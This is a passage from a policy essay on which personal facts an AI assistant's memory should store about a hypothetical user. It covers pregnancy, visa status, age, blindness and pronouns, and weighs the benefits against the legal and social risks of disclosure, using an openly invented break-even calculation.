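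*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on advice about quitting smoking and found that an explicit instruction helped. Without one, the models named prescription drugs in 62 to 90% of their answers to a question about pregnancy, about as often as for other users. When the researchers told the models not to recommend such drugs in pregnancy, none of the spot-checked answers did. The 62 to 90% range may overstate the danger, because it also counts answers that name a drug to warn against it.

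Robin would need many such instructions, for medicines, exercise, food and travel, and some would reveal her pregnancy when the assistant books a dinner. It works better to give the assistant a standing instruction to ask any user who might be pregnant whether she is before it advises on medicines or hard exercise. Experts on abortion who contributed to *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) also recommended getting context before giving advice. One said disclosure is selective, since a woman might tell her husband but not her mother.

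Storing a pregnancy in memory also carries a legal risk. *Over 900 women charged for criminal conduct during pregnancies* (Resnick, 2026) reports on charges brought in 23 states in the three years after *Dobbs*. With about 3.6 million births a year in the United States, that is roughly one charge for every 12,000 births. The rate varies widely by state. Pregnancy Justice, an advocacy group that tracks the cases, counted 192 in Alabama in the first two years, or about one for every 600 births there. Prosecutors would seldom need a memory entry as evidence, because a hospital usually knows about the pregnancy. A parent, an employer or a partner is more likely than a prosecutor to harm Robin.

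The entry would also be out of date within months, perhaps sooner and without notice. The assistant should therefore ask again and store the label only if Robin requests it, set to expire on her due date. The same rule should cover her medical records. According to OpenAI, conversations that use connected health accounts can create memories if the user has memory on.

The strongest case for storing is that an assistant can't ask about something it doesn't know is relevant, and the fitness results suggest that the hidden risk is greatest in requests that look harmless. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. But few people remember their lab results, whereas Robin knows she is pregnant and would often say so. Kempermann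 and colleagues asked people which facts they would mention when seeking health advice, and on average 4.5 of their top five were among the five that professionals considered most relevant. People may say less in practice, so an assistant that asks by default will miss some cases.

### The student visa: keep it for one conversation

Robin's visa affects perhaps two answers a year, about jobs, travel or how many courses she takes, but an error could make her lose the right to stay. She usually has the visa in mind when she asks such questions. An instruction like "suggest only campus jobs" would be wrong once she qualified to work off campus.

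Immigration officials have already sought students' data from technology companies. EFF, a digital rights group, lists subpoenas from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and its parent department. One sent to Google in April 2025 concerned Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, and Google gave ICE data the following month. The Intercept (2026) reports that this subpoena cited no reason beyond an immigration inquiry and included a request that Google keep it secret indefinitely. ICE withdrew two other subpoenas about another student protester, Momodou Taal.

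Such a subpoena should not reach memory entries, and the government already knows about the visa. But a system that stores visa facts could easily also store that Robin once worked too many hours. Robin never asked the assistant to keep any of this, so it should use the visa fact only for the current chat.

The best objection to leaving out Robin's visa status is that she might ask "Should I drop statistics?" on a bad day without mentioning her visa, and an assistant that knew about it could warn her. However, the question looks nothing like the stored entry, so the system might not retrieve it. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested this kind of problem with invented users who each had about 2,000 stored facts, of which about four determined whether a request was sensible. Ordinary search methods struggled to find those four. Robin's memory would be much smaller, which makes the search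 easier. Still, a line in the reply telling anyone on a student visa to check with the university first would protect her without a record.

### Age: keep it for one conversation

Robin's age changes few answers, and a model would probably guess it about right. She doesn't want anything in particular done differently because of it, so there is no instruction to store in its place. An entry reading "23" will be wrong after her next birthday, but a birth year would stay correct. Few people could use her age to harm her.

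An assistant can, however, estimate a user's age without storing it. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the age the user gives, the topics of conversation, the times of day when the user is active and how long the account has existed. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has been moving every under-18 it detects to a restricted version without romantic language since August.

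So the usual argument that a statement corrects a guess fails for age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system can treat an adult as a teenager even if they gave a date of birth. Someone who chats mostly about homework might well look like a teenager. To reverse the decision, Robin would have to give an outside company, Persona, a selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI her date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting her age. The memory entry "the user is 23" would not have the same effect, and shouldn't, because a 14-year-old could create one too.

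Knowing a user's age doesn't guarantee protection either. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, where Fowler works. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent.

The assistant should keep Robin's age for one conversation. The strongest argument for storing it longer is that the provider already has an estimate, so an entry would expose almost nothing new and could improve some replies. That argument is weak for Robin, who is about the age a model would assume, but strong for a user of 70. Models tend to assume older people are younger than they are, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that knowing the user made advice look worse more often for people over 35. The assistant should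 offer to store an older user's birth year.

### A break-even sum

These decisions weigh many small benefits against a rare, large harm. All the numbers in this sum are invented, and the unit of cost is one mildly wrong answer. Suppose that storing a fact avoids 50 wrong answers a year at a cost of 1 each, and that disclosure would cost 100,000. Storing pays only while

yearly chance of disclosure < (50 × 1) / 100,000 = 1 in 2,000

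The probability to use here is the added risk of exposure from storing the attribute. Exposure can come through housemates and misdirected emails as well as courts and thieves, so this risk can be much higher than the average user's chance of a government content request, which is about 1 in 2.7 million a year.

Stored facts can also spoil answers, and that cost comes off the benefit. The table applies the sum to Robin.

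| Entry | Wrong answers avoided × cost of each | Cost of answers spoiled | Cost of disclosure | Storing pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, as an instruction | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Blindness | 200 × 1 = 200 | 20 | 9,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Pregnancy | 5 × 20 = 100 | 10 | 45,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Student visa | 2 × 50 = 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Age | 3 × 1 = 3 | 5 | 100 | Never |

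If the yearly chance is 1 in 200 for every entry, only her pronouns and her blindness are worth storing. Unlike her visa, her age wouldn't be worth storing even if nobody else could ever read it, because it would spoil more answers than it improved.

Changing one number at a time, with everything else as before, reverses each of the five results.

| Number changed | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
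| Wrong answers avoided, blindness | 200 | Under 65 | Storing stops paying |
| Cost of each wrong answer, pregnancy | 20 | Over 47 | Storing pays |
| Cost of disclosure, pronouns | 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Storing stops paying |
| Yearly chance of disclosure, visa | 1 in 200 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Storing pays |
| Wrong answers avoided, age | 3 | 40 | Storing pays |

A blind person who uses an assistant once a week would therefore do better to mention her blindness each time than to have the assistant store it. Encrypting the memory makes disclosure through the company less likely, but the assistant could still disclose a user's visa status in the emails it writes, so encryption alone might not change the result for that attribute.

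The calculation so far compares storing a fact with not knowing it, but the assistant can also ask. Suppose each question counts as a loss of 1 for Robin. Five questions about pregnancy add up to a loss of 5 a year, less than the 10 that the stored entry would cause, so storing is never better. If the assistant fails to ask one time in five, the loss without storing is 4 + 20 = 24, and storing is better below about 1 in 3,200. Asking about her blindness 200 times a year would cause as much loss as the wrong answers it prevented, so the result there doesn't change. If the assistant can ask about a fact, a high loss per error is therefore a weak reason to store it, and frequent need is a much better one.

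The sum also gives a tiny chance of disaster the same weight as a steady nuisance if their average harm is equal. Someone who would repeat themselves any number of times to avoid deportation could reasonably reject that weighting.

### The same user in two countries

Suppose Robin spends the year in Dublin instead of the United States, and nothing else about her changes. The decisions about storing her blindness and her age would stay the same, and the decision about her pregnancy probably would too. Irish law doesn't punish a woman for ending her own pregnancy, but most of the likely harm from disclosure comes from people close to her. The harm from disclosure would have to fall from 45,000 to below 18,000 for storing her pregnancy to be worthwhile.

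Moving abroad also protects a person more than it protects their stored data. Thomas-Johnson, who is British, had already left the United States for Geneva, according to The Intercept, when Google gave ICE his data. The Robin in Dublin would have the same problem if an American company held her visa history and she wanted to return.

The risk of storing pronouns could vary the most from place to place. In a country that punishes transgender people, an entry that is convenient in Dublin could lead to an arrest if an officer opened the user's phone. Users travel and their saved data goes with them, so an assistant shouldn't base its default on the country where someone signed up. If it asks before saving, the user can take into account a trip the assistant doesn't know about.

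### A law that changes a year later

Suppose that Robin asks the assistant to store all five facts in March, and that the following March her state passes a harsher law on each subject. The entry on her pregnancy expired on her due date, so an investigator would find nothing in memory, although the old chats might remain. The entries on her blindness and her visa would still give the government little reason to search her stored memories, and a law on age would more likely make companies check users' ages than search their memories. The entry on her pronouns, which looked the most harmless in the sum, has no end date, so it would still be there when the law changed, and for a transgender user it could become evidence.

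Waiting for a change in the law may be a mistake. Bach (2026), who studies prosecutions over conduct in pregnancy, writes that *Dobbs* did not, strictly speaking, cause them to escalate. Researchers have found more than 2,200 such prosecutions since 1973, mostly outside abortion law. In most of the cases Pregnancy Justice counted, prosecutors used laws on child abuse or endangerment. A user who checked only whether her state allowed abortion would have misjudged her risk of prosecution.

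Enforcement can also vary while the law stays the same. Blythe (2026) reports in *Body of Evidence* on a recent attempt to prosecute teenagers over an abortion in Durham, North Carolina. Such charges are rare in the state, and Durham's elected district attorney had joined a pledge in 2022 not to spend resources on criminalising personal medical decisions. A local prosecutor's views are therefore not a reliable reason to store a user's pregnancy. The end date is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on predicting enforcement. For pronouns, where an end date makes little sense, the assistant could ask once a year whether to keep the instruction.
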